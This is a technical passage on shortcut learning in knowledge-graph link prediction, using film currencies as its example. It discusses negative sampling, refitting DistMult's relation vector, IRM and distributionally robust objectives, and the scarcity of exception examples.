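The choice of negatives also affects shortcut use. If training compares each true triple with 100 random entities out of roughly 15,000, the dollar will be among them less than 1% of the time. The loss on a British film could then be low even if the model ranks the dollar above the pound. To correct this reliably, training would need to include the dollar as a negative for every exception or compare the correct answer with all entities.

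DFR has a close equivalent in DistMult. With the entity vectors frozen, the difference between the scores of the dollar and the pound for a film h is

$$\sum_k r_k\, h_k\, (\text{dollar}_k - \text{pound}_k)$$

which is a weighted sum with the relation vector r as the weights. Researchers could refit r by logistic regression on equal numbers of dollar films and exceptions. They would have to leave those films' currencies out of the original training, since the film vectors could otherwise have memorised them. If the refitted model then did well on further exceptions, the film vectors must have contained the relevant information, and the original model had given it too little weight. If it did no better, the vectors may lack that information, and changing the relation vector alone would not help.

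IRM would need at least two collections of films in which the dollar's share differs, such as films from different decades. A random split of one graph doesn't provide them.

The main obstacle is the small number of exceptions. Splitting the 46 exceptions evenly between training and refitting would leave 23 for each, while the relation vector they must fit may have hundreds of coordinates. A validation set similar to the test set would contain five exceptions, so each film would change worst-group accuracy by 20 percentage points. Researchers could pool exceptions from many relations that have a default answer, or look for more such films in the full Freebase.

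Published tests of group-based training on default answers in knowledge graphs are hard to find. *Towards Understanding Link Predictor Generalizability Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) addresses the related problem of test links that differ from the training links, and cites Sagawa and colleagues' work. *Distributionally Robust Graph-based Recommendation System* (2024) applies a robust objective to recommendations, which are links between users and items. The objective prepares the model for any distribution within a set distance of the training data. It needs no group labels, but it also doesn't single out the links for which a known shortcut fails.
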